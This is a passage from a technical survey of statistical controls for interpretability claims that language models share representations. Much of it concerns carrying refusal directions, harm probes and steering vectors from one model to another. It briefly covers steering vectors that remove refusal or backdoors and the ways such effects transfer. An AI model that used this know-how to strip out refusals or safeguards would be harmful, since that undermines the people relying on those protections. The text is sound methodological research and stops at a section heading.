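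Procrustes similarity scores the best rotation on the same words used to fit it, so overfitting raises the score. Overfitting also raises the shuffled score, because a new rotation is fitted to the wrong pairs. For two unrelated models of width 2,048 with equal variance on every axis, the earlier formula of $0.85\sqrt{d/n}$ gives a chance score of about 0.50 for 6,000 words. Many of the models are wider, which would raise the chance score. The measured floor of 0.40 is probably lower because the variance is uneven. The formula gives 0.40 for about 1,300 axes of equal variance. Rescaling the score so that the floor is 0 and a perfect fit is 1 changes the 0.77 to about 0.62.

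The steering score has a floor near zero for two reasons. First, the test words were not used in the fit, so a rotation fitted to the wrong pairs maps them to arbitrary directions. Second, Murphy and Brostow subtract the average effect of each steering vector and the average change in each scored word before comparing. Without that step, two unrelated steering vectors might seem to agree because any disturbance makes certain common words more likely.

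This score compares two vectors inside the same target model. Steering each model with its own vectors and comparing the effects between models gave an agreement of only 0.44 to 0.51. So a carried vector can act much like the target's own vector even though the two models respond less similarly to their own vectors.

A low floor also doesn't show that a test is demanding. A similarity above 0.002 rules out only that the two tables are unrelated, which nobody would expect of two models trained on English. Stricter baselines are much higher. The output vectors $u_t$ alone, without any derivatives, give a kernel similarity of 0.64, and models with re-initialised layers also score far above 0.002. Another check removed everything that could be predicted from word co-occurrence counts and from GloVe, an older set of word vectors built from such counts. The similarity fell only from 0.78 to 0.72,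 which is better evidence than the shuffle that the models share more than simple word statistics.

### Shuffling within categories

Murphy and Brostow also shuffled class names within broader categories. They compared the 23 language models with 19 image classifiers, which had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered classes without seeing any text. They attached the class names only for the comparison, and used 161 of them. Agreement was 0.245 on a score based on shared nearest neighbours and 0.336 by kernel similarity. Shuffling all the names gave a floor of 0.013, and shuffling them only within the broader categories gave 0.068.

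The higher floor shows how much of the agreement can come from categories alone. A model pair that matched dogs with dogs and vehicles with vehicles, but got every breed and make wrong, would easily beat the full shuffle. The real agreement is well above both floors, so the models also agree on distinctions within categories.

Steering gave a more mixed result. Vectors carried from language models to image classifiers raised the target class's score, relative to the other classes, by an average of 3.10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 20. With a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs, the increase was 0.06 nats. However, about two-thirds of the 3.10-nat increase also went to the target's closest relatives in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Only 0.96 nats was specific to the target, which gained more than all of its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.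 The comparison with shuffled pairs alone would therefore probably make the match seem far more specific than it is.

For refusal, one could group the harmful prompts by kind of harm and shuffle the pairing only within each group. If a map fitted on the shuffled pairs transferred a direction for a harm such as weapons or fraud as well as the correctly paired map did, the correct pairing would add little information beyond the kind of harm.

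### Carrying a harm probe through a rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan used shuffled pairings to test whether a rotation can transfer a probe for harmful prompts from a transformer to a model without attention. They measured AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

With the correct pairing, the probe carried from Llama to the state-space model Falcon-Mamba had an AUROC of 1.00, both on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and on pairs matched for wording and sentence structure. Falcon-Mamba's own probe also scored 1.00. Fitting the rotation on mismatched prompts reduced the carried probe's AUROC to 0.33.

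A score of 0.33 is worse than guessing, and means the classes are separated by about 0.6 standard deviations in the wrong direction. An arbitrary probe can score this low if harm accounts for much of the variance, because the probe will then overlap somewhat with harm, and the overlap can have either sign. Other shuffled controls in the paper gave 0.43 for the recurrent model RWKV-6, 0.52 for the hybrid Zamba2 and 0.51 for Falcon-Mamba on another set of prompts. Shuffled maps should average about 0.5, but a single one can score well above or below that, so a proper null distribution needs many shuffles.

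Perfect scores can hide differences between probes, so Bosco and Srinivasan ran a harder test with eight categories of prompt. They left out one category at a time, fitted both models' probes and the rotation on the other seven, and tested on the one left out. The target's own probe and the carried probe both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the target's own probe scored 0.78 and the carried probe 0.75. The carried probe beat the shuffled control in all 16 tests with Llama and Mistral as sources. It also beat the control in all 14 categories of a second dataset, BeaverTails.

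This control apparently shuffles the pairing rather than the labels. The paper's main text calls it "shuffled-category", but its appendix describes a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts. If so, the 16 wins are good evidence that the two models' activations are related, but the 16 tests are far from independent because they share most of their fitting prompts and all have the same target.

These wins don't distinguish a shared representation of harm from a shared division of the prompts into harmful and harmless. A full shuffle pairs many harmful prompts with harmless ones, so it breaks the match between classes as well as the match between individual prompts. The parallel drop on the discrimination category doesn't distinguish the two either, because a carried probe that lay along the target's own axis would also do badly on the same categories.

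Refitting the rotation on prompts shuffled within classes would be more informative, because the carried probe's AUROC is hard to predict. The rotation would still carry A's difference of means to B's, but a trained probe usually isn't parallel to the difference of means, and the rotation would send the rest of the probe in an arbitrary direction. If the AUROC fell well below 0.95, it would show that the pairing of individual prompts matters.

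Another of their experiments gives some evidence that a map between models can carry information about harm that the target's few labelled examples don't contain. They used between 4 and 64 labelled prompts in the target model both to fit a map that carries a direction from the source and, separately, to compute the target's own difference of means. A map that contained only the classes should do about as well as the direct method, because it would rebuild the target's axis from the same few prompts. On a category of harm outside the fit, the carried direction did better at every number of prompts, by 0.032 to 0.046 in AUROC. However, the source direction came from many more labelled prompts, and the gain disappeared on familiar categories.

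They also shuffled the pairing for a flexible ridge map and measured the cosine between refusal directions on held-out prompts. The cosine was 0.95 with the correct pairs and 0.17 with shuffled ones. Random source directions put through correctly paired maps reached cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's refusal direction. Shuffling gives a lower baseline because it removes the map's bias towards the refusal axis, the bias that a sceptic would worry about.

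### Dictionaries trained to be shared

Shuffles are harder to interpret when researchers train the correspondence into a model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one sparse dictionary for four language models with about 1 billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number is meant to refer to the same feature in all four. During training, all four models process the same text. About half of the time, they jointly determine which features switch on. Otherwise, one model, picked at random, determines the features for all four. Each decoder is also trained to reconstruct its own model's activations from the other models' features.

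If all four models jointly determine which features are active at test time too, each feature is on or off in all of them at once, which produces part of the correlation between its values. Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected features separately for each model, and the median correlation between models was then about 0.79. They report correlations about 1.8 times as high as for separately trained dictionaries whose features they matched afterwards.

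One shuffled baseline for such a dictionary compares a feature in one model with a differently numbered feature in another. Ognev and colleagues used this baseline when they measured which words each feature promotes. They found far more overlap between features with the same number than between mismatched ones, which shows that same-numbered features tend to correspond across models. But the training enforces the shared numbering, so the baseline can't show whether the models would have had corresponding features anyway.

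The other option is to give the models different texts. Doing this only at test time would lower the correlation for almost any dictionary whose features respond to the text, regardless of how those features arose. Retraining the whole dictionary on mismatched texts would test whether training can produce agreement between unrelated activations.

Training the dictionaries separately avoids pushing their features to match, but it requires a search for each feature's best match. A shuffled baseline should repeat that search on the shuffled data, because the best of many thousands of chance correlations will be higher than a typical one.

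### Control tasks and shuffled labels

Researchers have trained probes on arbitrary labels for years. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Each word keeps its label wherever it appears, so the probe can do well on new sentences by memorising words. Selectivity, which was close to zero for the first-layer word-form probe in Llama-3-8B, compares a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on this control task.

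The same worry applies to directions within one model. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) took pairs of inputs that differ in a single concept, for 27 concepts. For each concept, they computed a direction from the difference in activations and trained a linear classifier on the same activations. They then normalised the directions and the classifiers' weights, and multiplied every direction by every classifier's weights. The result was close to the identity matrix, so each direction lined up with its own classifier and much less with the others. They take this as support for their theory that models represent concepts linearly.

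Arbitrary labels would probably give much the same pattern. With a single pair of inputs, the weights of a standard penalised classifier are exactly parallel to the difference between the two activations, whatever that difference means. With several pairs in a space of thousands of dimensions, the differences are nearly perpendicular to each other if they are mostly noise. The classifier then gives them all similar weight, so its direction is close to that of the average difference.

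One could check this by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which input is labeled as having the concept, then recomputing both vectors. Any alignment that remains is not evidence about the concept.

A split-half test removes the problem by computing the direction from half of the pairs and training the classifier on the other half. With arbitrary labels, the cosine would then be 0 on average. The same test works for two differences of means. In the earlier example of 256 prompts, where the real difference between the classes has a squared length equal to 10% of the variance, directions from two halves of 128 prompts each would have a cosine of about 0.76.

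That number is also useful for comparing models. If A's direction comes from one half of the prompts and B's from the other, even a perfect map couldn't be expected to do much better than 0.76. A reported cosine of 0.7 could thus be close to the best possible. (Like other tests on new prompts from the same source, the split-half test can't tell a concept from a difference in length or style.)

The most direct label shuffle for testing whether two models share a concept uses the same arbitrary labels to compute a direction in each model, maps model A's direction into model B, and compares it with B's own. This needs no new model runs, so a researcher with stored activations could try a thousand labellings quickly. If the refusal directions matched no better than most of the arbitrary ones, their cosine would reflect how well the map predicts activations in general.

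A higher score for refusal would be harder to interpret, because the two classes differ systematically under refusal labels but not under coin-toss labels. A fairer version, suggested by Hewitt and Liang's idea, is to sort the prompts into topics and assign whole topics to the two classes at random. The labels are still meaningless, but they apply consistently to new prompts, so the difference between the classes doesn't vanish as the number of prompts grows.

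For example, suppose that the map's overall R² is still 0.48, but 20 equally large topics account for 30% of the variance in B's activations and the map predicts the topic averages perfectly. With 256 prompts, coin-toss labels give a typical cosine of 0.69, while randomly grouping the topics gives about 0.94. A refusal cosine of 0.96 would then be far above the coin-toss baseline but only slightly above the topic baseline.

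## Experiments that use untrained networks as the control

Running the comparison on untrained networks can show how much of a match arises because both models receive the same words. Shuffling the pairing can't show this, because it breaks the link between the two models' texts. An untrained network has the architecture of a language model but random weights, so nothing it has in common with another network can come from training. Comparisons of untrained networks sometimes still find a lot of agreement.

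### Why untrained networks agree

An untrained model assigns every token a random vector, so "bomb" is no closer to "explosive" than to "teapot". But a token gets the same vector wherever it occurs. Suppose we average the token vectors of a prompt, and let $c$ list each token's share of the prompt. The average is $E_A c$ in model A and $E_B c$ in model B, where the columns of $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the two models' token vectors. The differences of means are then

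$$r_A = E_A(\bar c_1 - \bar c_0), \qquad r_B = E_B(\bar c_1 - \bar c_0)$$

Both directions come from the same difference in word frequencies. A linear map that takes each token's vector in A to its vector in B also takes $r_A$ exactly to $r_B$. If A has width 2,048, such a map can fit up to 2,048 different tokens exactly, and more approximately. So if the harmful prompts often contain words like "bomb" and "steal", the two refusal directions can match even though neither network can complete a sentence.

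Random layers keep much of this structure. Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves the angles between vectors when the width is large. If the layer then sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, an angle $\theta$ between two inputs becomes an angle $\theta'$ with

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Cosines of 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become about 0.32, 0.61 and 0.91, so pairs that start out more similar stay more similar. Skip connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream, preserve even more of the original similarity structure. If the random weights are small, attention spreads almost evenly over earlier tokens, so even a template token that ends every prompt receives roughly an average of the words before it.

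There is some evidence that shared tokens matter. *Perturbation* (2026) compared how perturbing one item affects others in seven untrained copies of RoBERTa-large. Among 33 items with no tokens in common, the copies showed no consistent pattern (p = 0.72). Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, tested whether related concepts with dissimilar names had unusually similar activations. In untrained versions of two models, none of 20 tests was significant.

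Untrained networks can agree substantially on ordinary prompts, which share words. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) re-initialised every weight in seven language models and compared their activations on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average CKA between the untrained models was 0.46, with most pairs between 0.31 and 0.54. Every pair of trained models scored above 0.5.

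### Which weights to randomise

Researchers can randomise all the weights, only the transformer blocks (the attention and feed-forward layers), or only one of the two models.

| Random weights | What can still produce a match | What a higher trained score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, in both models | Shared tokens, length and position | The models learned something in common, perhaps only word meanings |
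| The blocks, in both models | The above, plus word meanings in the trained embeddings | The trained blocks contribute |
| Everything, in one model | Whatever the tokens predict about the trained model's activations | Training the other model contributes |

Keeping the trained embeddings matters most for words missing from the prompts used to fit the map. Suppose those prompts are ordinary questions that never mention bombs. With random embeddings, A's vector for "bomb" is nearly perpendicular to everything in the fit, so the fit provides no useful information about where the map should send it. With trained embeddings, "bomb" lies near words like "blast", and the map may send it to roughly the right place. A fully random control can therefore score near zero even when a few word meanings would be enough to produce the match.

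Steering experiments need a trained target model, because an untrained one has no refusals to count. The source model can be untrained, which would be a useful test of the map that Armstrong and colleagues fitted with harmful and harmless prompts. Differences in wording could probably separate many of those prompts in an untrained source's activations, and that may be all such a map needs. If recovery stayed near the original 102% with an untrained source, the original result wouldn't require anything the source had learned.

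### Tokenizers and weight scales

Models from different families usually split text differently, which lowers the untrained score. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature from a model with random blocks that is active on the token "lat", whether in "latimes", "superlatives" or the surname "Dovlatov". A second model whose tokenizer keeps "superlatives" whole would have no close counterpart to this feature.

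Training can make up for differences between tokenizers, since both models can learn what the word means. The gap between trained and untrained scores will therefore tend to be larger for models with different tokenizers, whatever the concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* largely avoids this problem by using only words that are single tokens in all five of its model families.

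The size of the random weights matters too, because it determines how much of the embedding survives. If each of $L$ layers adds a vector of length $g$ in an unrelated direction to an embedding of length 1, the cosine between the final residual stream and the embedding is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + L g^2}}$$

For 32 layers, this is 0.87 when $g$ = 0.1 and 0.17 when $g$ = 1. Heap and colleagues drew random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. By their measures, the resulting models resembled the trained ones more than models with the actual starting weights did, especially for larger models. They suspect this is because weights change so much in size during training.

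Matching the variance of the weights doesn't fully reproduce the scale of trained activations. Cárdenas Piepereit found that untrained versions of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 appeared far more similar to each other than the trained versions did. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.81 to 0.82 for the untrained pair and 0.013 to 0.015 for the trained pair. A Procrustes score was 0.95 for the untrained pair and 0.11 to 0.12 for the trained pair. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the difference to a few very large coordinates that dominate the trained activations.

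That seems right, but chance could explain all four results. If two models have unrelated activations on $n$ items and the same effective dimension, standard CKA is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)/d_{\text{eff}}}$$

The study used 24 pairs of concepts. If the scores included all 48 concepts, an effective dimension of 200 would give a CKA of 0.81 and, by the earlier formula for rotations, a Procrustes score of 0.94. If a single axis dominated each model, typical values would be about 0.02 for CKA and 0.12 for Procrustes. So the untrained networks may look similar only because their activations are spread over more axes. A score based on nearest neighbours, which is less sensitive to extreme coordinates, was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones.

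Scores from trained and untrained networks are comparable only if they have the same chance level. Shuffling the pairing for both kinds of network would test this.

### Random blocks with a trained output layer

Murphy and Brostow randomised the blocks in ten language models but kept the trained embeddings, output vectors and final normalisation. They computed each word's vector by passing its output vector back through the layers. With random blocks, the similarity between models' word tables in late layers was 0.57, compared with 0.64 for the output vectors alone and 0.78 for the original trained models.

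The score of 0.57 with random blocks is far above the shuffled score of 0.002, but Murphy and Brostow point out that it isn't a chance level. Skip connections carry the output vectors through the random blocks almost unchanged, so the score mostly measures how well the trained output layers agree. Trained blocks raise the score by 0.21 over random blocks, but by only 0.14 over the output vectors alone. The smaller gain seems the safer figure because random blocks also add noise.

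Neither subtraction shows whether the agreement in the full models is the same agreement plus something extra. A more direct test removed from each model's word table the part that its own output vectors predict. The similarity of what remained rose from 0.40 in early layers to 0.54 in late ones, compared with 0.002 after shuffling. This is fairly strong evidence that the trained blocks of different models do something similar.

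Results for vision models varied more. Randomising the blocks of image classifiers cut the effect of steering from 6.39 to 1.81 nats. These effects multiply the odds by about 600 and 6, respectively. The first is roughly twice the effect reported earlier for vectors carried from language models, so the setup was presumably different. Most, but not all, of the effect therefore depends on trained blocks.

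Self-supervised vision models, which learn from images without labels, scored higher untrained than trained. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to 14 such models and compared the class vectors with language models' word vectors. Agreement was 0.140 for the trained models and 0.174 after they randomised the blocks and refitted the classifier. The shuffled score was 0.014, so a researcher who ran only the shuffle would have reported a match ten times as high as chance.

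One possible reason is that a classifier on random features still groups classes that look alike, and such classes are often related in meaning. The trained vision models' activations did agree with the language models' activations, at 0.215, so the negative result applies only to the class vectors.

A trained readout can also produce nearly all of the agreement. Some image encoders are trained alongside a text network to match pictures with captions. When Murphy and Brostow used the trained text network to define word vectors inside the image network, random image networks agreed with each other at 0.40 to 0.77, and trained ones at 0.41 to 0.64. Without the random networks as a control, agreement that came from the text network would have been attributed to the image networks.

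### Word statistics as a baseline

Any language model learns that "bomb" and "explosive" appear in similar contexts, and so do much simpler methods that only count which words occur near each other. A fully random network doesn't encode this similarity. Two trained models could therefore match far better than untrained ones and still share little beyond what such counts capture.

Murphy and Brostow built two more tables of word similarities, one from co-occurrence counts over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and the other from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. They then removed from each model's own table whatever a weighted sum of these two tables could predict. The similarity between models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72, so the two tables account for little of it. However, this method would not remove the effects of longer-phrase statistics or of word similarities that GloVe captures poorly.

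GloVe does much better as a source of steering vectors. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations from GloVe vectors to the image patches in Qwen3-VL-2B, then used them to change which object the model named in a photograph. This worked in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for vectors from language models. Limiting the language models' rotation to 300 dimensions, to match GloVe, lowered their figure to 74%. Comparing the 87% with a shuffled rotation would not show that simple word vectors can produce more than half of the effect.

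The same baseline would be easy to run for refusal. This would involve averaging the GloVe vectors of the words in each prompt, treating the result as model A's activation, and transferring the harmful-minus-harmless difference into model B. If this recovered most of the native effect, producing the original match would require little more than a list of harmful words and their neighbours in GloVe space.

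### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Another way to argue that two models share a feature is to find an autoencoder feature in each with the same description. Heap and colleagues tested whether such descriptions require a trained model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, mostly using 100 million tokens of text. They did the same for three random versions of each model: the original starting weights, random weights similar in magnitude to the trained ones, and random weights in the blocks with the trained embeddings kept.

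A language model wrote explanations for 100 features per autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge which marked tokens the feature was actually active on. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and random versions had overlapping accuracy curves. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the random ones. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector, accuracy fell to near chance. This supports the idea that consistent token vectors are enough to produce features that are easy to explain.

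The features differed more between random and trained models than their scores did. In the random models, most features were active on only one or a few tokens. The published examples include features for "trainers", "papers" and "Stark" (in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark"). In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of those still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores can't show whether autoencoders find something learned in trained models.

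A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results, but points out that the three sampled features they examined from the random models were all single-token features. The commenter also says that the scoring method partly explains the similar scores. Both points seem correct, because a feature that is active on one word is about the easiest kind to explain. Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that reached different conclusions in other settings. In one, the same type of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

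*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control, which randomises parts of the autoencoder but keeps the trained language model. Its baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. But one of the best baselines is only partly random, because each feature vector can move as long as it keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A vector can therefore still reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma-2-2B, which has width 2,304, that is about 29 times the standard deviation of a chance cosine.

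Two features with the same description in different models are weak evidence that the models learned the same thing, particularly if both features are active on a single word, because two transformers with random weights could both have a feature for "trainers".

### What the difference can show

No published study appears to have transferred a concept direction between two untrained language models. The closest work, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), transfers steering vectors between language models of different widths using EMB2EMB, a method that fits a map between the models without using any transformer blocks. As *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes it, EMB2EMB fits a linear map on the two models' vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applies it to a steering vector. This suggests that trained token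 vectors can be enough to fit a useful map. But the steering vectors also come from trained models, so the work doesn't show what would happen with untrained networks.

The experiment would take little compute. One would randomise the weights of both models, run the same prompts, refit the map and recompute both refusal directions. The evidence for learned agreement is the trained score minus the untrained one. A high untrained score doesn't necessarily indicate an error, because the two untrained networks do respond to the same words in corresponding ways.

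Whether untrained networks are a demanding baseline depends on the score. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how widely each dimension of image representations recurred across 79 untrained vision architectures. This recurrence predicted accuracy on human odd-one-out judgements (r = 0.67), but not how well the dimensions accounted for activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (r = 0.06). Among trained models, the second correlation was 0.74.

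When scores are near their maximum, a small difference between them can understate the improvement. If the cosine is 0.90 for untrained models and 0.96 for trained ones, the share of the native direction's squared length that the carried direction misses falls from 19% to 8%.

A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because the untrained networks might match on particular words while the trained ones match because both recognise harmful requests. A contrast set with similar wording in both classes, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?", would help separate these cases. Bosco and Srinivasan's carried probe had a perfect score on pairs matched for wording and sentence structure, so those pairs would be a good first test for untrained networks.

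## Tests on text that the map or the direction was not fitted to

Tests on held-out text measure how much of a match between trained models depends on the particular prompts. Papers often describe a result as "held out" without saying from what. The term can mean several things because a comparison uses three sets of prompts: one to fit the map, one to compute the direction and one to score the result.

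### Three separations

| What researchers keep apart | Chance match this removes | What can still produce a match |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for the map and prompts for the direction | The map fits noise in the same prompts that define the direction | The map learns the class difference from other prompts of the same two classes |
| Prompts for the direction and prompts for scoring | A direction from meaningless labels separates its own prompts | Differences in length, style or source that recur in new prompts |
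| One kind of text and another | The map learns the class difference, or the direction picks up habits of one dataset | A neighbouring concept that accompanies the tested one in both kinds of text |

The first two separations need only new prompts from the same sources, and they remove large effects. In the earlier examples, random labels gave a cosine of 0.62 on the prompts used to fit the map, and classes 5.7 standard deviations apart on the prompts used to fit the direction. Both figures fall to about 0 on new prompts.

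Neither separation controls for systematic differences between the two sources. Suppose the difference of means has two perpendicular parts of equal length, one for the concept and one for the style of the datasets. On new prompts from the same sources, the gap between the classes along this direction is 1.41 times the length of the concept part. On prompts from sources without the style difference, it is 0.71 times that length, half as large. If the direction contained only style, the gap would remain unchanged on new prompts from the original sources and would be zero on prompts from sources without the style difference.

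Researchers can change the kind of text they use to fit the map, find the direction or run the test. If the text used to fit the map doesn't mix harmful and harmless requests, the map can't simply learn to convert one model's difference between the two classes into the other model's. If the direction comes from a second pair of datasets, a match is less likely to depend on peculiarities of the first pair. Testing on new text shows whether the effect extends beyond prompts that resemble the contrast set.

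Bosco and Srinivasan used an intermediate test, leaving out one category of harm at a time. The test category is new, but the map was still fitted to harmful and harmless prompts from the other seven.

### What the 2025 transfer studies kept apart

Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. The vectors were for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. According to Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Oozeer's team trained their maps on the same data that defined the steering vectors, relied mainly on a nonlinear autoencoder, and had mixed or negative results with linear maps.

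This design lacks the first separation. As shown earlier, a map that closely fits its contrast set makes almost any labels match, and a nonlinear map has more freedom to fit than a linear one. The changes in behaviour are still real, and may be enough for someone who wants to disable a backdoor. But they are weak evidence that the two models shared a direction before anyone fitted the map.

Bello and colleagues fitted their maps on general text instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which share a tokenizer. For base models, the fitting text was ten million tokens of The Pile, a large collection of pretraining text. For chat models, they mixed in logs of real conversations, about a third of the data. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmless Alpaca instructions and 128 harmful AdvBench instructions, and tested it on harmful AdvBench prompts. GPT-4.1 rated whether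 each response was harmless. Over a range of strengths, the carried vector had about the same effect as the native one, whether it was carried from the 2B model to the 9B model or from the 9B to the 2B.

They also ran this test with a map fitted only on pretraining text. That version is more informative, because chat logs may well contain harmful requests and refusals. The test prompts and the harmful half of the contrast set both come from AdvBench, so the experiment can't separate harm from AdvBench's style. The baseline was no steering, so it would be useful to also test a random source vector carried through the same map.

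Such a control matters particularly here because their formula for carrying the vector applies the map's matrix and then adds its offset, which should cancel for a steering vector, as explained earlier. The offset is the same whatever the vector means, so if it were long compared with the matrix's output, vectors for quite different concepts would point almost the same way in B. It probably doesn't dominate entirely, since a carried vector for dogs did make Gemma-2-9B write about dogs.

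A second test in the same paper used multiple-choice questions about a model's inclinations, such as whether it would agree to work unobserved. For each question, Bello and colleagues took the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, once with the native vector and once with the carried one. The two sets of differences correlated highly across questions. But both sets came from the same model answering the same questions, so they would correlate highly even if neither vector had any effect (at a strength of zero, the correlation would be exactly 1). Subtracting the unsteered difference for each question first would have tested whether the two vectors cause the same changes.

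Another of their results shows what can happen when a map is scored on the same vectors it was fitted to. They took sparse autoencoders for the two Gemma models, each with 16,384 feature vectors, and used least squares to predict the smaller model's vectors (of length 2,304) from the larger model's (of length 3,584). The error on those same vectors had a total norm of about 114, far below the error for random matrices, and they took this as strong evidence that the two sets of features are linearly related.

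The number looks like chance. If every feature vector has norm one, as is usual for such autoencoders, the norm of the whole matrix is $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. Least squares on unrelated data accounts for a share $d/n$ of the squared norm, here 3,584/16,384 or 22%, which leaves an error of

$$128\,\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{3{,}584}{16{,}384}} \approx 113$$

The two autoencoders number their features independently, so there is also no reason to expect feature 500 in one to correspond to feature 500 in the other. The random matrices may have done worse only because their entries were larger. With entries of variance one, the matrix would have a norm of 6,144, and the same calculation would give an error of about 5,430. Fitting on half of the features and testing on the other half would have settled the question.

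Chen and colleagues used different text to fit their maps, compute their directions and test them, all in one experiment. They fitted the maps on general internet text. They computed the directions from EuroParl, a collection of translated parliamentary proceedings. For each language, they subtracted the average activation on English tokens from the average on that language's tokens, across 100 pairs of examples. They then steered Gemma models on 163 prompts from a set of instructions, none of which asked for a reply in another language, and counted how many replies were in the intended language.

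On average, the carried vectors moved the models towards the intended language. They worked about as well as the native vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others. Vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, possibly because the internet text used to fit the map contained little of the rarer ones. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

A random vector is also unlikely to make a model answer fluently in a particular language, such as Finnish, so the result is fairly convincing even without a random-direction control. However, Chen and colleagues did use some labelled data from the target model, because they reset the strength of each carried vector using that model's activations on text in the vector's language. They also carried vectors only within one model family, where shared tokens could account for more of the match than they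 would across families.

The table compares these two studies with the two from 2026 that the rest of this section covers.

| Study | Text for the map | Text for the direction | Text for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello and colleagues, refusal | The Pile, with or without chat logs | Alpaca and AdvBench | AdvBench |
| Chen and colleagues, languages | Internet text | Parliamentary proceedings | General instructions |
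| Armstrong and colleagues, refusal | Ordinary questions, with or without harmful and harmless instructions | Alpaca and five collections of harmful prompts | New prompts from the same collections |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness | Wikipedia | TruthfulQA | New questions from TruthfulQA |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | Wikipedia | Yelp reviews | New Yelp reviews, shortened for steering |

### How far a map reaches beyond its own text

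Armstrong and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence on how a map depends on the text it was fitted to. They sorted ordinary questions into nine domains, including school mathematics, programming and general knowledge in English and in Spanish. For each pair of models, they fitted a map on 600 prompts from one domain and tested it on new prompts from all nine.

Halfway through the layers, the average held-out R² was 0.48 in the domain a map was fitted on and −1.94 in the others. R² was negative for 90% of the 72 pairs of different fitting and test domains. The worst was −3.82, for maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on the mathematics problems of GSM8K. A single map fitted on all nine domains reached 0.47, so a common map does exist, and the single-domain maps failed elsewhere because they were not fitted on text from the other domains. Maps fitted on eight domains had an R² of −0.62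 on the one left out.

These negative values look worse than they are for carrying directions. R² compares the map's predictions with the average activation of the domain it is tested on, so getting that average wrong also lowers the score. One of the paper's controls was a map fitted on mismatched prompts from all nine domains. Such a map can predict little more than the overall average, and it scored −1.44. The average squared distance between a domain's own average and the overall average must therefore be roughly 1.4 times the variance within a domain.

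If the domains are about equally spread out, a map that always predicted its own domain's average would score around −3.2 on the other domains, clearly worse than the actual −1.94. Likewise, always predicting the average of the other eight domains would score about −1.8 on the held-out one, compared with the actual −0.62. So the maps transfer some information to new domains.

An error in the map's average prediction also has no effect on a carried direction, because it cancels when one class average is subtracted from the other. Subtracting the mean error within each domain before computing R² would therefore give a more useful score for carried directions. It would measure how accurately the map predicts the differences between prompts, even where all its predictions are off by the same amount.

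For refusal, what matters is how the carried direction behaves. Armstrong and colleagues changed only the map's text and left the direction and the test prompts alone:

| Text for fitting the map | Recovery of the native refusal effect | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 mathematics problems | 2% | 0.46 |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 0.88 |
| The same, plus 512 harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% | 0.96 |
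| The same, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts from the tested collections | 102% | 0.97 |
| The same, plus 256 of each from the tested collections | 102% | 0.995 |

The other datasets were BeaverTails for the harmful prompts and Dolly for the harmless ones. The 54% has a 95% interval of 37 to 70%, and the result varies with the target model, from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. Having nine times as many prompts could explain part of the rise from 2 to 54%, but is unlikely to explain all of it, since a map fitted on only 600 prompts spread over the nine domains still had an R² of 0.27 across them.

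A change of format can matter as much as a change of topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, a set of science questions, but a map fitted on them carried over only 16% of the benefit of a direction for picking correct ARC answers. That direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer, and the map had been fitted only on questions. Adding the proposed answers to 200 questions from each of the two tested datasets raised the figure to 88%.

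### The coverage score

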